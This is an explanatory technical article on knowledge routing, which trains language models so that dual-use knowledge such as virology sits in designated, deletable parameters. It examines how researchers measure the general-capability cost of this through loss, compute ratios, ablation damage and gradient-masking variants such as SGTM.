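# The capability cost of forcing knowledge into designated parameters

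## What is knowledge routing, and where can it cost performance?

Knowledge routing trains a neural network so that what it learns from one kind of text, such as virology papers, ends up in parameters the developer chose before training. Deleting those parameters after training should remove most of the virology knowledge and leave the rest of the model working. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the technique that later work builds on.

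Deleting the parameters does little harm to performance, but training the model this way may do more. Routing withholds part of the learning signal from most of the network, so the network can learn less from the same text and end up worse at things it was meant to keep. Researchers have measured this damage in language models of up to 5 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest commercial systems, and mostly by testing how well the model predicts the next piece of text.

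### How a language model learns

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training text contains the actual next token, so a program can score each prediction. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, or next-token loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, 50% gives 0.69, and 1% gives 4.6. Lower is better, and researchers report the average over many tokens.

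The prediction depends on the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers it uses to compute an output from an input. Each parameter has a gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Backpropagation computes all the gradients in one pass, applying the chain rule backward from the loss through the layers. An optimizer then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch of examples. Ordinary training doesn't restrict which parameters store a fact. Facts about viruses spread across parameters that the model also uses for chemistry and grammar, so nobody can simply remove those facts afterwards.

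Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose neurons work on each position separately. A neuron uses one set of weights to turn the vector at its position into a single number, and a second set to write a multiple of a fixed vector back. The MLP's output is the sum of what its neurons write, plus a constant. Setting one neuron's weights to zero therefore removes its term from the sum without changing the other terms in that layer. Each attention head also adds its own term, so a developer can reserve heads as well as neurons.

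### One general batch and one virology batch

Masking a gradient means multiplying it by zero before the optimizer uses it. In ordinary training, a parameter w with gradient g moves to w − ηg, where η is a small step size. With routing, it moves to w − ηmg, where the mask m depends on both the parameter and the example. In the simplest scheme, m is 0 when the example comes from the domain to be removed (the target domain) and the parameter lies outside the reserved set. Otherwise, m is 1. The loss function does not change, and the masked parameters still contribute to the prediction, but they are not updated on that example. In a 2024 talk on gradient routing, Alex Turner, who supervised the original work, gave an example in which tokens like "tree" or "forest" update only the few dimensions set aside for trees.

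In a toy network with a single MLP of ten neurons, two neurons are designated for virology. The other eight are shared, as are the attention heads and the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors.

A general batch contains the sentence "The castle had a high stone ___". The developer switches the virology neurons off for text like this, so only the shared parameters make the prediction. The optimizer updates them using the gradients from backpropagation, which makes "wall" a little more probable. The virology neurons do not change because they contributed nothing to the prediction.

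The next batch is about virology and includes the text "The genome of the virus sits inside a protein ___". The true next word is "capsid", and all ten neurons contribute to the prediction. Suppose that "capsid" and "wall" are the only candidates, and that the shared parameters favour "wall" because it is more common in general text. Using invented numbers, say they give "capsid" a score of −1 relative to "wall", which the logistic function turns into a probability of 27%, for a loss of 1.31. Backpropagation computes gradients for all the parameters, but the mask zeroes the shared ones, so training updates only the two virology neurons. After many such batches, these neurons add 3 to the score of "capsid", which brings the total to +2, the probability to 88% and the loss to 0.13.

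In this literature, ablation means deleting the designated parameters or setting them to zero. In this example, it removes the weights into and out of the two virology neurons. The +3 disappears, the −1 remains, and "capsid" returns to 27%. (In a real run the −1 would drift, because general batches keep changing the shared parameters.) If all ten neurons had learned from the virology text, the eight shared ones would hold part of the +3, and ablation would not remove that part. Researchers use the term "leakage" for target-domain knowledge that gets into the shared parameters despite routing.

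The sentence about the capsid also contains information about English word order and how proteins fit together. The shared parameters learn none of this from that sentence and have to learn it from general text, if it appears there.

Published methods differ from the toy version in ways that affect how much capability is lost. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reserves some of the network's existing neurons and attention heads, and switches them off only for text confidently identified as general. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds small extra groups of neurons, one per domain, and switches a random one on during some general batches. It also lets a fraction of the target-domain batches update the shared parameters. Raising that fraction makes the model more competent in the domain but makes the knowledge harder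 to remove cleanly.

### Why anyone wants removable knowledge

The motive for knowledge routing is dual-use knowledge, which can serve both good and harmful ends. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of virology, which can help a researcher make a vaccine or help an attacker design a pathogen. AI companies now rely largely on training models to refuse harmful requests and on classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. Both leave the knowledge inside the model, where a determined attacker may get at it. Companies can also limit who may use which model, but Roland and colleagues point out that a user then gets either every capability or a model that is weaker in every area.

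A developer could instead train a filtered model from scratch, leaving the virology out of its training data, and knowledge the model never learned is hard to recover. But a vetted biosecurity lab may need the virology, and serving both the lab and the public then takes two full training runs. With more domains, each combination the developer wants to offer needs its own run. A single run with four removable modules, by contrast, yields 16 configurations, which the developer can choose among by deleting weights. Anthropic calls its results preliminary, has not applied the method to any production model, and is not sure it ever will.

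Filtering also depends on finding all the relevant text. Routing may tolerate missed text better because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues named absorption. Once labelled examples have made the designated parameters good at a subject, the model tends to learn unlabelled examples of the same subject mainly in those parameters too. If absorption still occurs in large training runs, it is a reason to accept some loss of performance.

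### Five places to lose

AI safety researchers call the performance or compute given up for a safety property an alignment tax. *Gradient Routing*, the forum post announcing the original paper of the same name, uses the term for the rise in loss on general data compared with other removal methods. A routed model can lose performance in five places, which a single figure like this can hide, and a developer who wants one model for the public and another for the lab has to care about all five.

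The complete model, with every module switched on, can be tested on general text and compared with the all-data baseline, an ordinary model trained on the same data without routing. The routed model may do worse because its shared parameters learned little or nothing from the target-domain text, and because general text could not make full use of the designated neurons. The first effect should grow with the share of text that is routed, which varies widely between experiments. In the children's stories that Cloud and colleagues used, 20% of the training data was routed, compared with 3.7% of the tokens in the Wikipedia experiment of Shilov and colleagues. In the main dual-use experiment of Roland and colleagues, the target domains together came to 1% of the general data, so a small performance loss there is weak evidence about the loss in the children's stories experiment.

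Ablation can further damage general performance. Suppose the virology neurons in the toy network had stayed on during general batches, and the score of +2 for "wall" in the castle sentence came from +1.5 by the shared neurons and +0.5 by the virology neurons. Deleting the virology neurons would raise the loss on that sentence from 0.13 to 0.20. Cloud and colleagues encountered this problem in practice and, after ablation, trained the model a little more on general data to repair the damage. This damage is measured by comparing the same model before and after deletion.

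Neighbouring skills are abilities outside the target domain that draw on some of the same facts, vocabulary or reasoning. They need to be measured separately, because a model's average performance on general text can look fine even when it has got worse at medicine or chemistry. It is hard to tell how much of this harm is due to routing. When Shilov and colleagues filtered out the articles labelled as biology, without routing, the model also did worse on medicine, chemistry and earth science. A filtered model is therefore a fairer baseline for measuring routing's effect on these skills than a model trained on all the data, because comparing with the latter would attribute to routing losses that come with any removal of biology.

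A routing method can pass every test of removal and still fail a lab that gets the model with its virology intact and wants it to be good at virology. Routing may have squeezed the subject into too few parameters, or taught it too slowly. In the standard configuration of Shilov and colleagues, the model before ablation predicted biology text only about as well as an ordinary model given 15% of the training compute. They had tuned that configuration for removal, and looser masking did much better.

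Knowledge routing also requires more resources. The extra modules take up memory even when most of them are off. Roland and colleagues, for example, gave an 800-million-parameter model four modules of about 49 million parameters each. The developer may also have to train the model for longer to recover lost performance, and has to find settings that work. According to the announcement post, careful tuning was needed to avoid a large rise in general loss, and that much tuning might be too expensive for larger models. However, the developer no longer needs separate training runs.

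### An early objection

In the forum discussion of that post, readers doubted that the tax could be low enough. One argued that a method that interferes throughout training might lower performance significantly, and that developers of frontier models would then not adopt it. This reader cited a 2016 paper on neural module networks and a 2020 paper on continual learning as earlier attempts at modular training, and said such attempts had never really caught on because a combined model can share its parameters in the best possible way. Another reader was unsure whether techniques like gradient routing could ever bring the tax below a factor of ten.

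The point about sharing is a good one. Ordinary training can keep virology apart from everything else if that lowers the loss, so a separation that has to be imposed probably doesn't lower it. The history is weaker evidence. Developers did not find modular training worth its drawbacks, but a developer with no use for deletion has no reason to accept even small ones. Mixture-of-experts models, which split their layers into many sub-networks, also complicate the history because they have become common. In those models, however, a learned router decides which sub-network handles which token, whereas in knowledge routing a person draws the boundary in advance and may draw it badly.

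The authors largely granted the risk. In their post, they had already named too high an alignment tax as the most likely reason the project would fail, and had admitted to a "meaningful hit" on general data even after tuning. In the same discussion, one of them put the chance at about 40% that a somewhat different configuration would localize knowledge much more stably and at a lower tax, both before and after ablation. Colleagues thought this plausible but less likely. Without such an improvement, that author saw no point in scaling up. The reason given for accepting a performance loss during training was a suspicion that later methods cannot robustly remove what the training objective has strongly reinforced, because it is too deeply ingrained by then.

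The 2025 research agenda *Selective Modularity* gave a fuller reply and proposed two repairs. The first restricts only which parameters update, leaving intact the signal that flows back to the others, which the original experiments had also cut into. The second occasionally trains the ablated version of the model during pretraining, so that it practices predicting general text without the designated parameters. The agenda still conceded that structures that make a model safer might prove "prohibitively costly" to its ability to fit the data, and held that experiments could already resolve the question.

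## How is the lost performance measured?

Suppose a routed model has a loss of 3.02 on general text and the all-data baseline has a loss of 3.00. The gap of 0.02 is hard to judge because loss doesn't fall at a steady rate. Shilov and colleagues point out that lowering loss from 10 to 9 takes much less data and compute than lowering it from 3 to 2. Early in training, a model can lower its loss with little data and compute by learning which words are common. Late in training, lowering it by 0.02 can take a noticeable share of the whole run. Datasets differ too, so a gap of 0.02 on computer code may be more or less serious than the same gap on virology papers.

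Researchers convert the gap in loss into training compute, the total amount of arithmetic done during training. They calculate how much less compute would have brought an ordinary model to the same loss as the model with designated parameters.

### From loss to compute

Roland and colleagues call their version of this measure the compute ratio. While training the all-data baseline, they measured its loss on held-out text about 100 times at equal intervals, separately for each dataset. They then fitted a curve to each dataset's measurements:

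L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, L(s) is the loss after s steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants chosen to fit the measurements. Solving for s gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given loss ℓ:

s = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

They calculate s for the judged model's final loss and divide it by s for the baseline's final loss. Every baseline step uses the same amount of compute, so the ratio of steps is also a ratio of compute. A ratio of 0.95 means that the model predicts this kind of text as well as the baseline did after about 95% of its training. A model that beats the baseline scores above 1.

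Roland and colleagues divide by the fitted value for the baseline's number of steps, rather than the actual number, so that errors in the fit affect both numbers in the ratio and largely cancel. Some error is likely because they lowered the learning rate (the step size) over the last 10% of training, which usually makes the loss drop faster than a smooth curve would predict. The 95% is therefore a position on the fitted curve, and the baseline's real loss at that point in the run may have been different.

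Shilov and colleagues fitted their curve to the final losses of four ordinary models, ranging from 34 million to 254 million parameters, each trained on an amount of text suited to its size. They report that their method had a compute penalty, the percentage of compute lost, of about 6% on general knowledge. This is close but not quite equivalent to a compute ratio of 0.94, because the penalty compares the routed model with a smaller ordinary model that finished training, whereas the compute ratio compares it with an ordinary model of the same size that stopped early.

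Both measures are more reliable for small losses, such as a ratio of 0.95, than for large ones, which can require extrapolating beyond the models that were trained. Rathi and Radford (2026) used a similar conversion in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to describe how much medical knowledge they had kept out of a model by filtering individual tokens. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 1/7000 of the compute. The smallest ordinary model they trained had 61 million parameters and roughly 1/900 of the compute, so 1/7000 lies outside the range they measured.

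### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the baseline finished with a loss of 3.00, of which 1.80 is irreducible: no amount of training would remove it, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other 1.20 shrinks as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.3. If C is the compute as a fraction of the baseline's total, the curve is

L = 1.80 + 1.20 × C^(−0.3)

The routed model has a loss of 3.02, which is 1.22 above the irreducible part. Setting 1.20 × C^(−0.3) equal to 1.22 gives C = (1.22/1.20)^(−1/0.3), or about 0.95. The loss rose by less than 1%, but that is equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute.

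The compute ratio depends heavily on the shape of the curve. With an exponent of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the same 0.02 rise in loss gives a ratio of 0.85. If the baseline had stopped after 1% of its training, its loss would have been 6.58, and a rise of 0.02 would have equalled a loss of only 1.4% of the compute used up to then. For small gaps, the share of compute lost is roughly the rise in loss divided by the product of the exponent and the reducible loss, here 0.02/(0.3 × 1.20).

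Roland and colleagues left the irreducible part out of their curve. If they had included it, a model whose loss fell below the assumed minimum would have no compute ratio. The omission makes little difference when the gap in loss is small. For a rise of 0.02, curves with and without an irreducible part both give a ratio of 0.95 if they have the same final loss and the same slope at that point. For a rise of 0.5, the curve without it gives 0.28 instead of 0.31.

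If the routed model learns in the same way as the baseline, only slightly more slowly, a ratio of 0.95 means that about 5% more training would close the gap. But if routing has permanently left the shared parameters without something they need, the routed model's loss may level off above the baseline's, and extra training may never close the gap.

### Which model to compare with

Comparing the ablated model with the all-data baseline measures the total performance lost through removal, while comparing it with a filtered model measures how much routing adds to that loss. The lab's version keeps its virology module, so its matching filtered model is trained on general data and virology but none of the other target domains.

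The loss in general knowledge that Shilov and colleagues found depends heavily on the comparison. Measured in equivalent compute, their routed model was about 6% behind the baseline trained on all the data, while the model trained without biology articles was 10% ahead of it. This filtered model trained for as many steps as the baseline, but used the steps that would have gone to biology on other subjects. The routed model's ratio to the filtered model is about 0.94/1.10, or 0.85, which makes the apparent loss 15%.

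The 6% figure is relevant to a developer deciding whether to make biology removable at all, and the 15% figure to one who has already decided to remove it and is choosing between routing and filtering. The filtered model's 10% gain seems too large to be explained by the extra text it was trained on. Biology made up only 3.7% of the tokens, so leaving it out made room for about 4% more general text.

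How researchers train the baseline also matters. Large batches often don't fit in memory, so training programs process them in pieces and add up the gradients before each update. Roland and colleagues tested whether it matters if each piece mixes general and target-domain text. In a single run with 200 million parameters, an unrouted model whose pieces each held only one kind of text scored 0.76 on the target domains and 0.95 on general text, relative to an unrouted model with mixed pieces. In their scaling experiments below 5 billion parameters, the baseline had mixed pieces and the routed models did not. The researchers compensated by showing the routed models more target-domain text, but some of the remaining gap may still come from this difference in batching.

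### Same parameters or same compute

Two models with the same number of parameters can take different amounts of compute to train, so researchers have to choose what to hold equal when comparing them. In an experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues matched the number of parameters in use at one time. The baseline had 2,048 neurons in each MLP, while the routed model used 1,856 shared neurons plus a module of 192. With all its modules deleted, the routed model has 9% fewer neurons per MLP than the baseline, so it may do worse partly because it is smaller.

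In the dual-use experiment, the shared part kept the baseline's full 6,400 neurons per MLP, and each module added 640. The ablated model is then as large as the baseline, but training costs more whenever a module is running. To keep the total compute equal, Roland and colleagues multiplied the length of training by

λ = baseline FLOPs / routed FLOPs

FLOPs, or floating-point operations, are the individual calculations that make up training. Their number is roughly proportional to the number of tokens processed times the number of parameters each token uses. A general token uses only the shared parameters, while a target-domain token also uses one module.

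For the model with 800 million parameters, this adjustment is tiny. Target-domain text made up about 3% of the training tokens, and each module had 49 million parameters, so λ is about 0.998. The formula assumes that no module runs on general text, but in this experiment one ran on a fifth of the general batches. Including those batches would lower λ to about 0.986. The adjustment would matter more with larger modules or more target-domain text.

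### When ablation inflates the loss

Deleting parameters can raise the loss on the target domain by more than the missing knowledge would explain. In the toy network described earlier, training on general batches makes the shared parameters give "capsid" a very low probability, and the virology neurons compensate whenever they are on. Without those neurons, "capsid" may get a lower probability than it would from a uniform guess over the vocabulary. With the 50,257-token vocabulary that Shilov and colleagues used, a uniform guess gives a loss of 10.8, while a probability of one in a million gives 13.8. Tokens with such low probabilities can raise the average loss even if the remaining network retains a lot of information about where each virology word belongs.

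Shilov and colleagues correct for this with logit calibration. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. After training and ablation, they add a separate adjustable number to each token's logit and train only those numbers. Because the number for "capsid" is the same in every sentence, it can correct the model's estimate of how common the word is but not its knowledge of where the word belongs.

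Suppose ablation lowers the logits of "capsid" and "virion" by 8 everywhere. Adding 8 to both undoes the damage, so the high loss was superficial. If ablation instead removes whatever made "capsid" more likely in one sentence and "virion" more likely in another, adding a fixed number to each logit can't restore it, and the loss stays high.

Shilov and colleagues chose the numbers by minimizing the target-domain loss plus 100 times the general loss, so that the correction would not worsen performance on general text. They calibrated the filtered models in the same way, but skipped calibration when comparing leakage across model sizes, to keep that comparison simple. They estimated leakage by matching the ablated model's loss to that of ordinary models, so an inflated loss would make the leakage look smaller than it was.

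Roland and colleagues account for superficial removal by briefly fine-tuning the ablated model, or training it further, on a small dataset of about half a million tokens from the removed domain. They record the lowest loss the model reaches. Fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that ablation only hid, but it can also teach the model something new, so they fine-tune the filtered models too.

### Does loss predict what a model can do?

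People use language models for tasks such as answering questions and writing code, so a rise in loss matters to them only if it makes the model worse at those tasks. There is good evidence that higher loss usually accompanies worse task performance. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained with different methods of stretching limited data, and all of them fell on a single curve relating loss to benchmark performance.

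Other studies found that loss does not always predict task performance. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero during training, and tested them on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Models with lower loss generally did better, but in three of the five groups of models, a model with lower loss sometimes did worse than one with higher loss. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss, and that even models with the same architecture and loss could perform differently.

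These comparisons varied the data, model size and training settings. None of those changes closely resembles routing, which deliberately changes where a model stores what it learns. A routed model and an ordinary model with the same loss could plausibly be good at somewhat different things.

Benchmarks can't simply replace loss, however, because they are too noisy to detect small differences between small models. In experiments with 150 million parameters, *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that a difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two percentage points of average accuracy. At that rate, the rise of 0.02 in the worked example would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that accuracy on individual tasks varied considerably between checkpoints,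 particularly in small models. A score based on the probability a model gives to the text of the correct answer was smoother, and may be better for testing small routed models.

Rathi and Radford's filtering changes how the model learns from medical tokens, so the loss on medical text can exaggerate how much ability is gone. Partly for this reason, they also gave their 1.8-billion-parameter models multiple-choice exams and open medical questions. They tried benchmarks on smaller models too, but even the unfiltered ones were too weak to give meaningful results. Shilov and colleagues relied on loss for a similar reason. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) used downstream benchmarks in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* and report that their 1-billion-parameter model matched a standard transformer.

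### Narrow damage and few runs

The smaller the damaged part of the general text, the less the damage raises the average loss. In the dual-use experiment of Roland and colleagues, the general data was 83% web text, 15% code and 1% general scientific papers. If the test text has the same mix, a rise of 0.5 in the loss on scientific papers adds 0.005 to the average. On the curve from the worked example, that is a compute ratio of about 0.99, while the same damage measured on the papers alone would give a ratio of 0.31.

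Researchers can measure the loss on individual tokens to see where it rises. Shilov and colleagues found that the higher loss on biology after ablation came from moderate increases across many tokens, not from a few extreme ones. In three example sentences, Roland and colleagues found the large increases on specialist terms such as "latency" and "fission". Both checks concern the removed domains, so researchers would have to examine general text in the same way to find narrow damage elsewhere.

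Ghosal and colleagues test individual facts instead. They turn a sentence into a fill-in-the-blank question and compute a truth ratio. This is the probability the model gives to the correct answer divided by the average probability it gives to several plausible wrong ones, after adjusting for the length of each answer. If the correct answer gets 0.3 and the wrong ones average 0.1, the truth ratio is 3. They count a fact as known when the ratio is above 1. They test facts that appear in several articles separately from facts that appear in only one, to see whether deleting an article's knowledge also damages related knowledge.

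Small drops in performance are also hard to separate from chance. Two training runs with different random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the data, end with slightly different losses. On the worked curve, a difference of 0.01 in loss changes the compute ratio by almost three percentage points. Roland and colleagues generally trained three models per method, but only one at 2 billion parameters and one at 5 billion. In the children's stories experiment, general performance was 0.938 ± 0.029 with routing and 0.961 ± 0.015 with filtering, and these 90% intervals overlap. The intervals also leave out uncertainty about the baseline, because all the runs share one fitted reference.

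Most of these measurements come from models that have only learned to predict text. Before releasing a model, companies train it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Roland and colleagues do not know how their method interacts with that training, which they say could strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. The loss in general performance from routing could also change at that stage, and a compute ratio measured beforehand can't be used to tell whether it would grow or shrink.

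## What does blocking gradients cost?

In the toy network, backpropagation ran as usual, and the mask then discarded the updates to the shared parameters. Cloud and colleagues' original method was coarser because it blocked the gradient partway through the backward pass. This also changed what the remaining parameters learned, and their models became clearly worse at general text. Shilov and colleagues later applied the mask to the parameters themselves, and they measured their 6% compute penalty on general knowledge with that version.

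Blocking gradients adds little compute to a training step, because multiplying gradients by masks takes far fewer operations than the surrounding matrix multiplications.

### The masked backward rule

Cloud and colleagues treat the network's calculation as a graph. Each node is a computed quantity, such as a neuron's output, and an arrow runs from each quantity to every other quantity that depends on it directly. Their rule for the backward pass is

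D(v) = Σ α(v,u) × D(u) × ∂u/∂v

D(v) is the gradient of the loss at node v after masking, and the sum runs over every node u that takes v as an input. The factor ∂u/∂v is the rate at which u changes with v. The calculation starts at the loss, where D is 1, and works backward. The developer chooses the weight α for each arrow and each training example. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation, while setting an arrow's α to 0 stops any gradient from passing back along it.

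Backpropagation uses the masked value D(u) to calculate D(v), then uses D(v) to calculate the gradients at the nodes before v. A single zero therefore changes the gradient at every earlier node that affects the loss through that arrow.

In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, one line of code is enough:

`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

`act` holds a layer's output. `detach` returns the same numbers, but PyTorch treats them as constants in the backward pass. The two terms add up to `act`, so the model's prediction doesn't change. Only the first term passes a gradient back, and it multiplies that gradient by the mask.

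The mask can also take values other than 0 and 1. With a mask of −0.75, the forward value is −0.75 × act + 1.75 × act, which is still `act`, but the gradient has its sign reversed and is a quarter smaller. The optimizer then changes the weights feeding those neurons in the direction that makes the correct token less likely. Cloud and colleagues used this value in their main language experiment.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

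They called the procedure Expand, Route, Ablate, and tested it on a 28-million-parameter model that learned to write children's stories. The target domain was every story that mentioned a tree, a forest or a woodland. To expand the model, they added 64 neurons to the MLP in each of the first five of its eight layers. They then trained it from scratch with routing, deleted the added neurons, and trained the remaining model on 64 general stories, usually for no more than two steps.

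The routing acted on each token separately, and its strength depended on how typical the token was of the target stories. "Tree" appeared only in those stories, so the original neurons in the first five layers got the full mask of −0.75. "Bird" was about four times as common in the target stories as elsewhere, and the original neurons received about 27% of its normal gradient. "Fish" was more common in general stories, and the original neurons received its full gradient.

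The loss on general stories rose in proportion to how much of the target text Cloud and colleagues had labelled and routed. For models trained on four times as many stories, they also printed the first two continuations each model wrote for a pair of opening lines. One opening introduced a kind girl named Lily and had nothing to do with trees. A model trained without the target stories continued it fairly fluently, but one of the routed model's continuations after ablation included "she saw a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty".

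Some of the routed model's broken sentences have a gap where "tree" would fit, such as "found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy". General stories contain no trees by definition, so a gap like that would not raise the general loss. This doesn't explain the bald man. The model's other continuation was mostly readable, and two samples are too few to measure the damage, but it was large enough to see in ordinary prose.

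Cloud and colleagues trained a control model with the same extra neurons, deletion and brief retraining, but without routing. Deleting the neurons had a negligible effect on its loss, so deletion was not harmful in itself. The neurons mattered in the routed model because routing had caused them to perform functions that the rest of the network didn't.

The routed model was already worse, at least on the target stories, before Cloud and colleagues deleted anything from it. They compared it with a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that corrupts a finished model's internal signals on target text. After removal and a little retraining on target stories, the routed model had a higher target loss than the RMU model, which looked like more thorough removal. But the advantage disappeared once they subtracted each model's loss before removal. The routed model must therefore have started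 with a higher loss on those stories than the ordinary model used for RMU, so part of what looked like removal was a failure to learn the stories properly during training.

They also saw validation accuracy fall significantly in an image classifier with 100 classes when they routed half the classes to one half of the channels in its internal representation and the rest to the other half. They had added a penalty on large activations too, but quick tests suggested that the routing caused the drop. This split is much harsher than setting aside a few neurons for virology, because every class loses half of the channels it could have learned to use.

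### Ablation damage in the virology model

The largest model in the original paper had 0.7 billion parameters and trained on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, plus some biology text of the kind the method was meant to remove. Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The mask on the other neurons in those layers was again negative, but so close to zero that it blocked the gradient.

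They reported the losses below. The change from the same model's loss before ablation is in brackets.

| Test text | Before ablation | After ablation | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |
| Virology text | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Virology text, leaving out the routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |

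A rise of 1.939 in loss means that the model's geometric mean probability for the correct next token fell by a factor of seven. Ablation hurt performance on general text more than on virology, the opposite of what a developer wants. After retraining, the probability for the correct token in general text was only about 3% lower than before ablation, while the loss on virology had recovered much less.

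The rise of 0.032 is measured against the routed model itself, so it excludes any damage that routing did during training, which is already part of the 2.925.

Cloud and colleagues also retrained the ablated model in two stages. They first trained it on general web text for 32 steps, about 4.2 million tokens, without letting the deleted neurons grow back. They then trained it for 20 steps on two virology examples, to see how easily the knowledge returned, and recorded the lowest loss it reached on each kind of text. So the 0.032 doesn't strictly measure the model after general retraining alone, although two examples probably didn't change the general loss much.

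The 0.032 figure may also understate what ablation took away. The main run stopped after 10,000 steps of a schedule meant to lower the learning rate until step 60,000, so the rate was still about 96% of its peak. Lowering the learning rate usually lowers the loss, so if the retraining used a smaller rate, the model would have improved even with no damage to repair. Giving the unablated model the same 32 steps of retraining would settle this.

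The recovery took only 4.2 million tokens of retraining, about 0.03% of the original training text. That is too little for a model to relearn its general knowledge, so most of that knowledge must have survived ablation in the shared parameters. The virology neurons had stayed on for general text during training, so the later layers had adapted to their output and needed a short period of retraining to adjust to its loss.

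A reader objected that the comparison between general and virology text was unfair, because the model had seen thousands of general sequences during retraining but only two virology examples. The authors then repeated the test, retraining on the original mixture, which included virology. The general loss again returned almost to its value before ablation, while the virology loss stayed about 0.1 higher. The evidence for removal is therefore weaker than the original table suggests, but the result still supports the conclusion that a little retraining can repair severe ablation damage on general text.

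### Masking activations or masking parameters

Damage done during training is harder to undo. Shilov and colleagues traced much of it to where the original method applied the mask, and proposed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). SGTM is similar to the first repair proposed in the *Selective Modularity* agenda.

A small example shows what goes wrong with a mask on activations. Suppose the earlier layers produce a number x. A shared neuron and a virology neuron both read it, and each outputs x. (Real neurons also apply a nonlinear function.) The layer then adds their contributions to the original number:

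y = x − 2 × (shared neuron) + 0.5 × (virology neuron)

This works out to y = −0.5x. If the correct virology word becomes more likely as y rises, the earlier layers should lower x.

The original method blocks the gradient at the shared neuron's output to protect that neuron from the virology text. Backpropagation then treats the output as a constant, so the −2 drops out and y appears to rise by 1.5 for every unit of x. Training therefore updates the earlier layers to raise x. But the shared neuron is still active, so raising x actually lowers y and makes the correct word less likely.

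The error can grow with more masked layers, because each one removes every gradient path through its shared neurons and passes only the remainder to the layer below. Many parameters in the original method learned from this altered gradient, because Cloud and colleagues masked only the MLP neurons in certain layers and still updated the attention heads and embeddings on target text.

The activation mask also misses some updates it should block. The −2 in the example is a down-projection weight, which multiplies the shared neuron's output on its way to y. Its gradient is the gradient at y multiplied by that output, and backpropagation can calculate this before it reaches the mask. The mask stops the weights leading into the shared neuron from changing, but the −2 can still change with every virology example. Knowledge that the developer wants to remove then collects in a weight that survives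 ablation.

SGTM avoids both problems by first running the whole backward pass without masks, so the gradient at x has the correct factor of −0.5. It then sets the gradients of the shared parameters, including the −2, to zero. The virology neurons in every layer still get accurate gradients, and the optimizer updates only them.

Cloud and colleagues' general rule already allowed this. They noted in an appendix that if a developer places the zeros only on arrows that leave parameters, each parameter gets a separate learning rate for each example. In all of their experiments, they applied their masks to activations.

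Masking parameters requires the developer to pass virology text and general text through the network separately. An activation mask can differ from one token to the next, but a parameter's gradient is normally a sum over the whole batch, so it mixes the contributions from both kinds of text. The batching experiment by Roland and colleagues suggests that separating the text can by itself make a model somewhat worse.

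A shared parameter could still change during a virology batch when its gradient was zero, because AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, moves each parameter according to a running average of past gradients and also shrinks it slightly at every step. Roland and colleagues followed Shilov and colleagues in giving each set of parameters its own optimizer, which can skip batches that shouldn't update those parameters.

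### What SGTM does with general text

Shilov and colleagues use a classifier to divide the training text into three groups. For text confidently labeled as target, the whole network makes the prediction but only the designated parameters are updated, as just described. Text with an uncertain label trains the whole network as usual. For text confidently labeled as general, they set the designated parameters to zero during the forward pass, so the shared parameters have to predict it alone.

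As in the toy network, neurons that are switched off don't learn, because setting all their weights to zero makes the gradients of those weights zero too. The stored values come back into use on the next batch.

The zeroing is meant to prepare the model for ablation by regularly training the shared parameters without the neurons that the developer will delete. In Cloud and colleagues' virology model, the shared parameters were not trained this way, and ablation raised the general loss by 1.939.

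### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

In the first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed the Spanish from the model. A language model had translated every English story to produce the Spanish text. The tokenizer was trained mostly on English and split Spanish into more tokens, so Spanish, the target domain, made up about 60% of the 1.2 billion training tokens. This share is extreme compared with the 1% in the dual-use experiment of Roland and colleagues.

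In the perfect-label setup, Shilov and colleagues treated all the Spanish stories as target text, a quarter of the English stories as general, and the rest of the English stories as uncertain. They then moved growing shares of the Spanish stories into the uncertain group to imitate a classifier that misses some target text. They let text in both languages update the embeddings, because much of the Spanish vocabulary never appears in the English stories.

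SGTM had a lower English loss than the original method at every tested rate of Spanish missed by the classifier, and it removed Spanish more thoroughly. But its English loss was higher than a filtered model's. When the classifier missed 1% of the Spanish, SGTM's final English loss was about the same as the filtered model's 80% of the way through training.

Not learning from the labelled Spanish stories can't explain that gap, because the filtered model didn't learn from them either. It trained once through the remaining text, so it saw the same English stories as SGTM, with no extra ones to replace the Spanish. Something else about SGTM must account for the loss of roughly a fifth of the training.

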